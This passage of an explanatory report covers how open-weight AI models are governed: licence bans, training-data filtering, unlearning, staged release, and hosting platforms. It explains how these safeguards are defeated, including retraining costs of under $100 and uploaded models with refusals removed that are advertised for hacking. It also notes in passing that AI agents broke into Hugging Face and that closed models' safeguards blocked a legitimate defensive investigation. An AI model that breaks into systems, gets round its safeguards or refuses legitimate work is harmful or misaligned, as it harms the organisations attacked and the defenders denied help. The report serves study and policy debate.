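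Cost alone doesn't explain this, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies may also fear setting a precedent. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that strengthened such terms could be used against them.

Companies can also settle disputes without a court. The company behind the coding tool Cursor used Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a service that runs models for customers. This raised the question of whether the company had given the credit that the model's licence requires. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, a commentary on a personal website, Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" and the companies seem to have resolved the matter privately. This left other developers without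 a ruling on what such a licence requires.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation as an example of how hard licence terms are to enforce. Meta would have faced obstacles at almost every stage:

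| What Meta would need | The situation |
|---|---|
| Rights in the weights | Doubtful in the United States, and a Chinese court would apply its own law |
| The researchers' agreement | Uncertain, because they could have obtained a copy without accepting Meta's terms |
| Terms that bind later users | Unlikely under contract law if the researchers got the model from someone else |
| Knowledge of the breach | Available, because the researchers had described their work in a published paper |
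| A defendant within reach | Unlikely, because an American court has little power over Chinese military institutes |
| A useful remedy | Unlikely, because neither money nor the end of a licence would remove the model |

Meta learned of the use because the researchers published their work. A military that wanted to keep a project secret wouldn't allow that. The ban let Meta say it had never approved the use. Choksi and colleagues discuss the criticism that use restrictions can be "governance theater", which protects the publisher from liability but does little about the harm. Meta may well have wanted to prevent military use, but its licence gave it no practical way to do so.

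### What a ban can still do

Use bans may discourage harmful use even without lawsuits. A company with a legal department will probably read the licence and avoid a model that forbids what it plans to do. Chae and colleagues think bans can also create shared expectations about acceptable behaviour, give users a reason to report abuse, and give hosting platforms grounds to remove a model. They propose adding an acceptable use policy to a revised version of Apache 2.0, so that the licence and the policy no longer conflict. The revised licence wouldn't be open source, and a developer would still need some legal right in the weights or a valid contract to enforce it.

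Takedowns have limits too. In March 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to get unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model removed from GitHub, but it eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people disputed its claims.

Bans would be easier to follow if developers used the same ones. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues that calls for standard clauses, with restrictions tailored to high-risk fields such as healthcare. Tailoring could help with bans that are too broad. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, forbids using the model to interpret medical results, which on its face would rule out a hospital tool that doctors had tested carefully. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* describes a licence generator that lets developers choose from 25 standard clauses. Users who knew these clauses could quickly see which ones applied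 to a new model, but developers would have no new power to enforce them.

The lawyer Kate Downing had doubted the whole approach in a 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible*, which Henderson and Lemley cite among earlier criticisms. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and forbid those by law. A law applies even to people who never saw a licence, and elected representatives can debate it, whereas private companies write their bans alone and can use them for their own benefit. The image company Midjourney once threatened in its terms to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringed copyright, while researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced protected works. It removed the threat after researchers objected.

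Shared norms also need people who will uphold them. Long-lived software projects such as Debian, a free operating system, have communities that set rules and debate them. Choksi and colleagues argue that models don't support this kind of cooperation well. Developers usually publish finished weights and rarely update them, and training is expensive, so outsiders can't easily contribute to it. Unlike code, weights also don't show who contributed what.

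Choksi and colleagues examined 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face and found that only 94,997 (8.5%) had any comments or proposed changes. Most models became obsolete quickly, some groups of users moved from one model to the next, and only a few communities lasted. The count doesn't include discussions of models on Reddit, Discord and GitHub. But someone who notices that the software firm's hiring model breaks a use ban may find nobody on its page to report it to.

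## Can safeguards be built into the model itself?

People who ignore a ban in a model's licence can still use all of the model's abilities, because the ban doesn't change the model. Developers can also try to shape the weights so that the model gives little help with certain harmful tasks, no matter who runs it.

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses may still be able to answer them, and people can weaken its refusals by fine-tuning it, even by accident. If the training data left out material about these viruses, the model gives poor answers even when it doesn't refuse. To improve those answers, somebody has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

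The main way to keep a model from learning about a subject is data filtering, which removes documents about that subject from the training data before training starts.

### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on equal amounts of text, which was unfiltered for one model and filtered for the rest. They then tested the models with a public quiz on related but harmless facts, so the results are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

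The filter worked in four steps:

1. The researchers took 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and 66,360 on general biology, which the makers of the quiz had collected.
2. A language model picked out technical terms from the papers on unwanted topics. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178.
3. A program searched every training document for these terms. It approved documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training data.
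4. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to cover the unwanted topics. The filter removed those above a set threshold.

The word search takes almost no computation and leaves only a small share of the data for the slower check in step 4. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped step 4 and removed every document the word search flagged.

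The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. The quiz has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Quiz, all options shown | Quiz, each answer judged separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search only, with step 4 added for the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

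The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the options, possibly because models learn tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original quiz. Filtering hardly changed general abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense.

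The unfiltered model had little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it scored 50% on the public quiz, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. A stronger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them twice on the 24,453 papers, which took about 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring back any of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those other methods. Filtering therefore protects well against restoring knowledge by accident, at least for this kind of knowledge.

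### The weak result for gpt-oss

According to Casper and colleagues, however, OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, the open-weight model they had put through worst-case testing.

It's hard to say why the results differ, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computation the filtering took. OpenAI's filter may have missed more of the relevant documents. The larger gpt-oss model is also about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and OpenAI built it to compete with other leading models. OpenAI's tests also assumed a well-funded attacker, while the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 17 hours on two processors. A filter could withstand those attacks and still fail against an attacker with more resources.

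Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the paper that compares it with gpt-oss, so the comparison isn't independent. But they published their models and filtering code, so other researchers can check the *Deep Ignorance* side of the comparison.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing harmful material from the training of a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's announcement, the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot extended its training. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

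Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which models write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. The models get the source code, a short hint and three attempts. These are the scores that Maier and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, report:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
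| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut version but still succeeds at four out of five tasks.

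According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model. Its cuts to the model's hacking ability may have been enough to meet this modest goal, since Moonshot places the model behind the best closed ones. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched a closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

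Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot built it on Kimi K3, so the cuts affected only the later training and couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. A full test would mean training a model with about three trillion weights from scratch without the hacking material. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much retraining would bring the score back to 90.5%.

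### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

A model learns specialist facts about viruses from a small share of its training documents, and it can write essays or fix spreadsheets without those facts. The knowledge used in hacking overlaps much more with the knowledge needed for useful work. A programmer has to understand how a flaw lets outsiders take over a program in order to repair it, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding. Removing everything that helps with hacking would probably also make the model worse at programming. Moonshot kept the general programming material, and most of the hacking ability remained.

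Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones. Filtering has also worked less well for some niche scientific subjects than for whole fields, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Filtering also does little to prevent toxic behaviour. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any large collection of text, whereas most models can't work out the details of an obscure experiment that way.

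### Supplying the missing text

A user can give a filtered model the material it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Many products now let a model search the web or read attached files, so models are commonly given outside material.

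O'Brien and colleagues argue that people who can find the right paper can read it themselves, so the model adds little. But a beginner may find the paper hard to understand, and a model can explain it. On the other hand, a model that knows nothing about a subject may search badly, as human beginners do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues made filtered models worse at using the supplied summaries by adding circuit breaking, a method that changes how a finished model processes harmful material. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

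The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in a closed model, because a company could train the model without the dangerous material and then give approved scientists access to a database that contains it. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what people add.

### What else a filter removes

Filters also remove harmless text. On a test set in which about a third of the documents covered the unwanted topics, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 98% of those documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

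Filtering training data with lists of offensive or sexual words can remove more text from some groups than others. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that such a list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities from a large web dataset. A word such as "lesbian" appears in pornography and abuse, but also in news reports and in people's accounts of their own lives. If a filter removes all of these, the model is trained on fewer ordinary uses of the word and may respond worse to people who use it.

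A biology filter could have a similar effect. The published sample of filter terms in *Deep Ignorance* includes a mosquito that spreads dengue and a birth defect that Zika can cause. An article about an outbreak in Brazil could easily contain both, and the strict filter would remove it. The model might then know less about diseases that mainly affect poorer countries. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* weren't designed to detect this. A filter that uses English terms may also remove too much English text while missing the information it targets in other languages.

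Filters can be more precise if they hide individual words and phrases instead of removing whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. An article about indoor farming that briefly mentions salmonella could then lose only the part about disease. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Hiding words reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, and it did less damage to knowledge of biology, though it still did some.

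Hiding the words also made the models easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, a model with the words hidden refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Even a precise filter removes whatever its maker chooses. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering for harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell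 whose text is missing.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering does not help once a model has learned the material. Retraining from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, an approach called unlearning.

Rathi and Radford describe a leading method called RMU. When a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that represents the text. RMU trains the model to turn unwanted text into a meaningless list while leaving its treatment of other text alone. Let h(x) be the list that the model now produces for text x, h₀(x) the one it produced originally, and r a fixed list of random numbers. Training minimises

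‖h(unwanted text) − r‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

The first term is small when the model's numbers for unwanted text are close to a random target. The second is small when its numbers for other text have stayed the same, and α sets the weight of this term. Circuit breaking has a similar objective, but it pushes the numbers for unwanted text in a direction unrelated to the original one rather than towards a random target.

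Tamper-resistant training also prepares the model for an attack. In a common version, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to restore the harmful ability and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. In simplified form, training minimises

error on ordinary tasks + λ × harmful ability after a simulated attack

A larger λ puts more weight on resistance and less on keeping the model useful.

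Methods designed specifically to resist tampering have done badly when other researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues report that developers often say these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by others, many failed within dozens of training steps, and the best lasted several hundred. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can use many examples. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A model can also resist the attacks its developer simulated but fail against others.

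Unlearning may fail because it hides knowledge without destroying it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research showing that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities but leaves them in place. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. After RMU, their models predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but they recovered almost immediately when retrained, while the filtered models improved gradually. A model's poor performance at release is therefore not a reliable sign that it will resist retraining.

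The advantage of filtering depends on how the developer does it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, retraining took 13 times as much text after hiding individual words as after RMU. It took only 1.5 times as much after removing whole documents, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*. That paper found a more than tenfold advantage for removing documents, but it studied a different subject, larger models and different rival defences.

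Two other ideas are less developed. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information about the unwanted topics to the training data, but this often increased the filtered models' scores on the quiz. Other researchers train a model to store a dangerous ability in a small, separate part of its weights. The developer deletes that part before release and can keep a complete version for trusted users.

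### How durable is durable enough?

Rathi and Radford are optimistic about filtering because it works better as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When medical words were hidden during training, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This figure describes how little the model knew before any attack, not how much computation an attacker would need.

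Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some rely on filtering the training data to make them safer. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving virus proteins out of the training data.

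Here too, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on virus proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, retraining the filtered models on the proteins that had been filtered out restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79.

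Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

Larger models would cost more to retrain. Between the two largest protein models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued up to three trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, retraining would cost around $47,000 to $79,000. This estimate is very rough because a language model may behave differently from a protein model. That cost would deter a curious student, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

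The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare filtering with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasises that filtering made a model over ten times more resistant than the alternatives did. Maiwald and colleagues consider how much it costs to overcome filtering and conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard. Both are right, because overcoming the alternatives costs so little that even ten times as much is a small sum. Filtering seems worth doing for specialist biology, since it adds less than 1% to the cost of training and withstands ordinary fine-tuning. But a developer who would consider a model too dangerous to release without filtering shouldn't release it just because its training data was filtered.

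Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used a quiz and collections of papers from a project that cost over $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. In that case, an attacker might spend $50 on processors and tens of thousands of dollars on experts. The protein models had no such protection, because most of the missing sequences were already public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes restricting access to the small share of biological data that is most open to misuse. This could work for unpublished data, since new data are expensive to produce, but it can't recall data that people have already downloaded.

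Retraining also takes skill, particularly for the largest models, which are difficult even to run. But only one person or group needs that skill, because people can share modified models, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out. If someone restores the missing ability and uploads the result, everyone else can download that copy.

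## Can release decisions and hosting sites limit harm?

Nobody can retrain a model without its weights, so a developer that doubts its safeguards can still decide who gets the weights, and when. Once the weights are public, hosting platforms make a similar decision about the copies and derivatives that people upload.

### Between closed and open

Irene Solaiman, who worked on release policy at OpenAI and later at Hugging Face, described a range of ways to release a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In simplified form, a developer can choose among these:

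| Form of release | What users get | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers from a model on the developer's computers | Filter requests, close accounts, replace the model | Outsiders can't examine the weights, and filters miss some misuse |
| Vetted access | Use of the model, sometimes without the usual filters, for chosen researchers or security firms | The same, plus checking who the users are | The developer decides who deserves access |
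| Gated download | The weights, for people who accept conditions or get approval | Turn applicants away | Any recipient can pass the weights on |
| Full download | The weights, for anyone | Publish warnings and corrected versions | Nobody can recall the copies |

A gated download offers less protection than it may seem. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it leaked.

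In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and tests the model between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In February it published only a small version with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

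Between these releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The version released in May scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's texts therefore seemed only slightly more credible than the August version's, and OpenAI could take that into account before publishing the full model. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

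But in August, two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. For more than two months, OpenAI withheld a model that people could already download in a similar form. GPT-2 was also weak by later standards, so the lack of misuse may show only that it wasn't very dangerous.

### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte* (2026), the company wrote in the model card that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, although it had trained the model to find security flaws. Between the announcement and the release of the weights, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. DoNews' *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted to limit the model's usefulness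 for attacks as far as possible while preserving its value for defence.

The delay applied only to the weights. DoNews reports that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from the first day. Z.ai still had the control that any company has over a model it hosts. It gave up that control over downloaded copies when it released the weights on 28 August, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged this in its announcement.

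A two-week delay before releasing a model's weights gives developers enough time to find some faults and train the model to refuse more requests. It also lets defenders use the model to look for flaws in their own software before attackers have the weights. Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for such flaws.

The time between 14 August and the release of the weights is too short to repair vulnerable software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical. If the affected programs' maintainers had learned of those 1,000 on 14 August, they would have had to fix more than 70 a day to finish before the release, and users would then have had to install the fixes.

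The delay also didn't produce reliable safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers got past them in most of their attempts a month later. More time might have made the safeguards stronger, but it wouldn't have made them impossible to remove.

Z.ai announced the two-week timetable before it had finished testing. A staged release is most useful when a bad result can postpone the next step, and a company that has already promised a date has a reason to keep it. Z.ai might have moved the date if the partners had found something alarming, but outsiders can't tell what result would have been bad enough.

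The one further condition in Z.ai's licence is that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). Everyone else may run the model, fine-tune it and sell products based on it. The condition could lead the largest cloud companies to watch for abuse, but someone planning a crime would be unlikely to use their services if they could run the model on their own machines. That takes powerful hardware (KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB), but a criminal group could afford it.

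### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026, offers developers a method for deciding how to release models whose abilities are close to those of the best available. The decision depends on four factors:

| Factor | What the developer considers | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
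| Deployment environment | Where and under what rules people will use the model | Anyone can use it anywhere, without the developer's oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer | All of these people get the model at once |
| Enabling capability | Which dangerous tasks the model makes possible | The developer must judge the most a skilled attacker could get out of the weights |
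| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year if hospitals and power companies improve their security.

Thresholds should be lower for open weights because the developer can't stop misuse after release. The framework has no formula for this, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose criminals try to use a model in 1,000 attacks a year, and society can cope with 50 successful ones. If a closed service blocks 90% of the attempts, 100 go ahead, and society can cope as long as no more than half of them succeed. With open weights, all 1,000 go ahead, and society can cope only if no more than 5% succeed. If easy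 access doubles the number of attempts, that maximum success rate falls to 2.5%.

The gap depends on how many attempts the closed service blocks. If it blocked only half, the closed model would reach the limit at a success rate of 10%, only twice the open model's 5%. The framework acknowledges that closed models' protections sometimes fail, for example when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. It also suggests that developers might be able to raise the thresholds for open models over time if outside researchers become good at finding threats early.

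The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
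| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and reassesses the model |

The yellow zone is the most difficult because the developer of a closed model can manage this level of risk by checking customers' identities and filtering requests, but neither measure applies to a downloaded copy. The framework therefore suggests alternatives to unrestricted downloads, such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

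The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. But GLM-5.3 eventually became fully downloadable, after which the earlier stages no longer restricted anyone. By the framework's own reasoning, a full release makes sense only if the remaining risk is acceptable without the developer's control. That would require GLM-5.3 to have become safe enough by 28 August, or defenders to have prepared well enough in two weeks, and the framework gives no evidence for either.

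If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't undo the release. Under the framework, others must then respond, which in practice would mean platforms removing copies and defenders preparing for attacks.

The method also relies heavily on the developer's judgement. It recommends weighing the four factors together instead of testing each one separately, and it leaves the detailed descriptions of unacceptable outcomes to a companion document. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai has a commercial interest in which zone a model falls into, because it sells access to its models and attracts users by publishing them. Still, it has put in writing that some models shouldn't be released openly, and outsiders can hold it to that.

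### The case for caution

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has benefited most software and AI development. But they argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least initially.

Much of the case for delaying release is that release can't be undone. Waiting six months means losing six months of benefits, but a mistaken release could cause harm for as long as people keep using the copies. A developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous a model is therefore has good reason to wait until it knows more.

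Seger and colleagues also doubt the comparison with open-source software, whose maintainers can usually repair a reported flaw. Some harms from a model, such as a new pathogen, have no quick fix comparable to a software update.

Developers can get many of the benefits of openness without making a model downloadable. Outside researchers can study it through special access, and companies can build products on a paid service. To spread power, a developer could share profits or let the public take part in decisions. But these measures depend on the developer's continued goodwill, whereas nobody can take back a downloaded model.

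Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how vetted access can work, because defenders could use the model while attackers had no legitimate way to get it. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that safeguards on a downloaded model would do little to stop a determined attacker. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers removed its safeguards.

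### The case for openness

After AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate. Their safeguards blocked the work, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A defender with an open-weight model doesn't need a supplier's approval to investigate, and can keep evidence of the break-in on its own machines.

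Vetted access has a similar problem, because a developer can give early access to large software companies and well-known security firms but doesn't know every hospital or volunteer project that will need protection. Those outside the programme have to defend themselves against the same attackers without these tools.

Another argument for open weights is that they spread power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, co-wrote an open letter in 2026 on why open weights matter to the economy. When he announced the agreement to buy Hugging Face, he said the letter's point was that open weights widen access to AI and spread leadership among many companies, institutions and communities. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with them, and a government can put pressure on those companies.

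Advocates of openness can accept that a release is irreversible and still object to delaying it. If a developer never says what evidence would be enough to justify release, a temporary delay can become permanent. Delay also harms people who would have used the model in the meantime, and this harm is harder to see than the harm to a hacked company.

The two sides disagree more about the most capable models than about ordinary ones. Seger and colleagues don't object to publishing a model that translates Dutch, and the framework would restrict some models even though one of its authors publishes weights for a living. They differ on how quickly defenders can respond and who should have to prove their case. The argument for openness is fairly strong for hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to repair their software. It is weaker for biological weapons, because knowledge doesn't protect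 people until somebody has developed, made and distributed a treatment.

These positions match the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open ones.

### When a rival publishes anyway

One company's decision to withhold a model doesn't stop another from publishing a similar one. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies had no common standard for open releases, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also noted that Meta had published its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

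By the autumn of 2026, Z.ai had published a model with hacking abilities similar to those of the one Anthropic had withheld. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone could still download a rival open-weight model that had scored higher in Moonshot's own test.

Developers often argue for publishing a model on the grounds that others will release similar ones anyway, so a company that waits loses users and prevents little harm. But if they all reason this way, they may publish something that none of them would have published alone.

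Limiting a model's release can still give defenders time to repair flaws. They had more than four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and attackers can't exploit the flaws repaired in that time on updated systems. A delay helps more if defenders use it and other developers also wait. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose common release tiers, in which developers of more dangerous models must provide stronger evidence of safety before opening them further. Such a system needs nearly all the leading developers to take part, including competing Chinese and American companies.

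### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform can affect thousands of derivative models whose developers will never read a risk management framework. It can set rules for uploads, require users to accept conditions before downloading, attach labels and warnings, and remove models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes platforms as one of the main remaining points of control after release, because the original developer no longer deals with users directly.

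Platforms are good at spotting some kinds of danger. Hackers have uploaded files to Hugging Face with hidden programs that steal passwords. People downloaded one fake model thousands of times because it appeared to come from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Hugging Face deleted it after a warning. According to OODA Loop's *hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to hugging face repository*, the platform now scans files for malicious code and shows users the results before they download anything, and it has verified the accounts of large companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia.

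A scanner can detect a password-stealing program because the program contains instructions that the scanner can recognise. A model's weights contain no such instructions, so scanning them doesn't show whether the model can help with hacking.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reported in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026 that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of its total, with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The figure doesn't show how many were dangerous, since it includes small, outdated models along with capable ones and omits any that uploaders didn't tag this way.

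In early October, Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several other models on the site, all described as unrestricted. Users had to accept conditions before downloading one of them, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders also advertised models for attacks, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

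The company may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but it didn't explain its decision, so uploaders can't learn the rule from it, though they can easily learn to choose a less provocative name. If Hugging Face banned every model with certain tags, uploaders could leave out the tags, which would make the models harder for researchers to count or study.

### Why intent is hard to judge

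Hugging Face's rule depends on what a model was designed to do, which the model's weights don't show. The platform could check the uploader's description, but a criminal can claim a model is for research, and a security firm may use the word "offensive" to describe legal tests of its customers' defences.

The platform could also test the model. But if the model wrote a working exploit, that wouldn't show why somebody had modified it, because the official version of GLM-5.3 can write exploits too, and so can the closed models that defenders use. Tests would also cost far more than scanning a file, particularly for models that need several expensive processors.

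People who work on this question are divided. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called models without safeguards "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against hackers and so has reason to stress the danger. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. He thinks Hugging Face should discuss its policy. When such models are widely available, a beginner doesn't need the skill or effort to remove the safeguards.

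The developer of one tool for removing safeguards argues that it produces a model that simply answers questions, and that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. No public data show how people use them. Woodward also considers unrestricted models effective for professionals who investigate security flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release.

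Andrew Arditi, a researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for a way to let people adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its restrictions. For security work, that might mean a model that explains malicious code and helps repair flaws but still refuses to attack a named company. A user with the weights could remove the remaining restrictions too, but fewer legitimate users would have a reason to.

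For now, a platform could apply a narrower rule that requires less guesswork. It could remove any model whose uploader advertises it for crime, and put capable models without safeguards behind a request form that asks who the user is. The form would stop mainly casual users, since a criminal can lie on it or get a copy of the model from somebody else. It would also exclude some honest people who have no institution to vouch for them.

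### Models of real people

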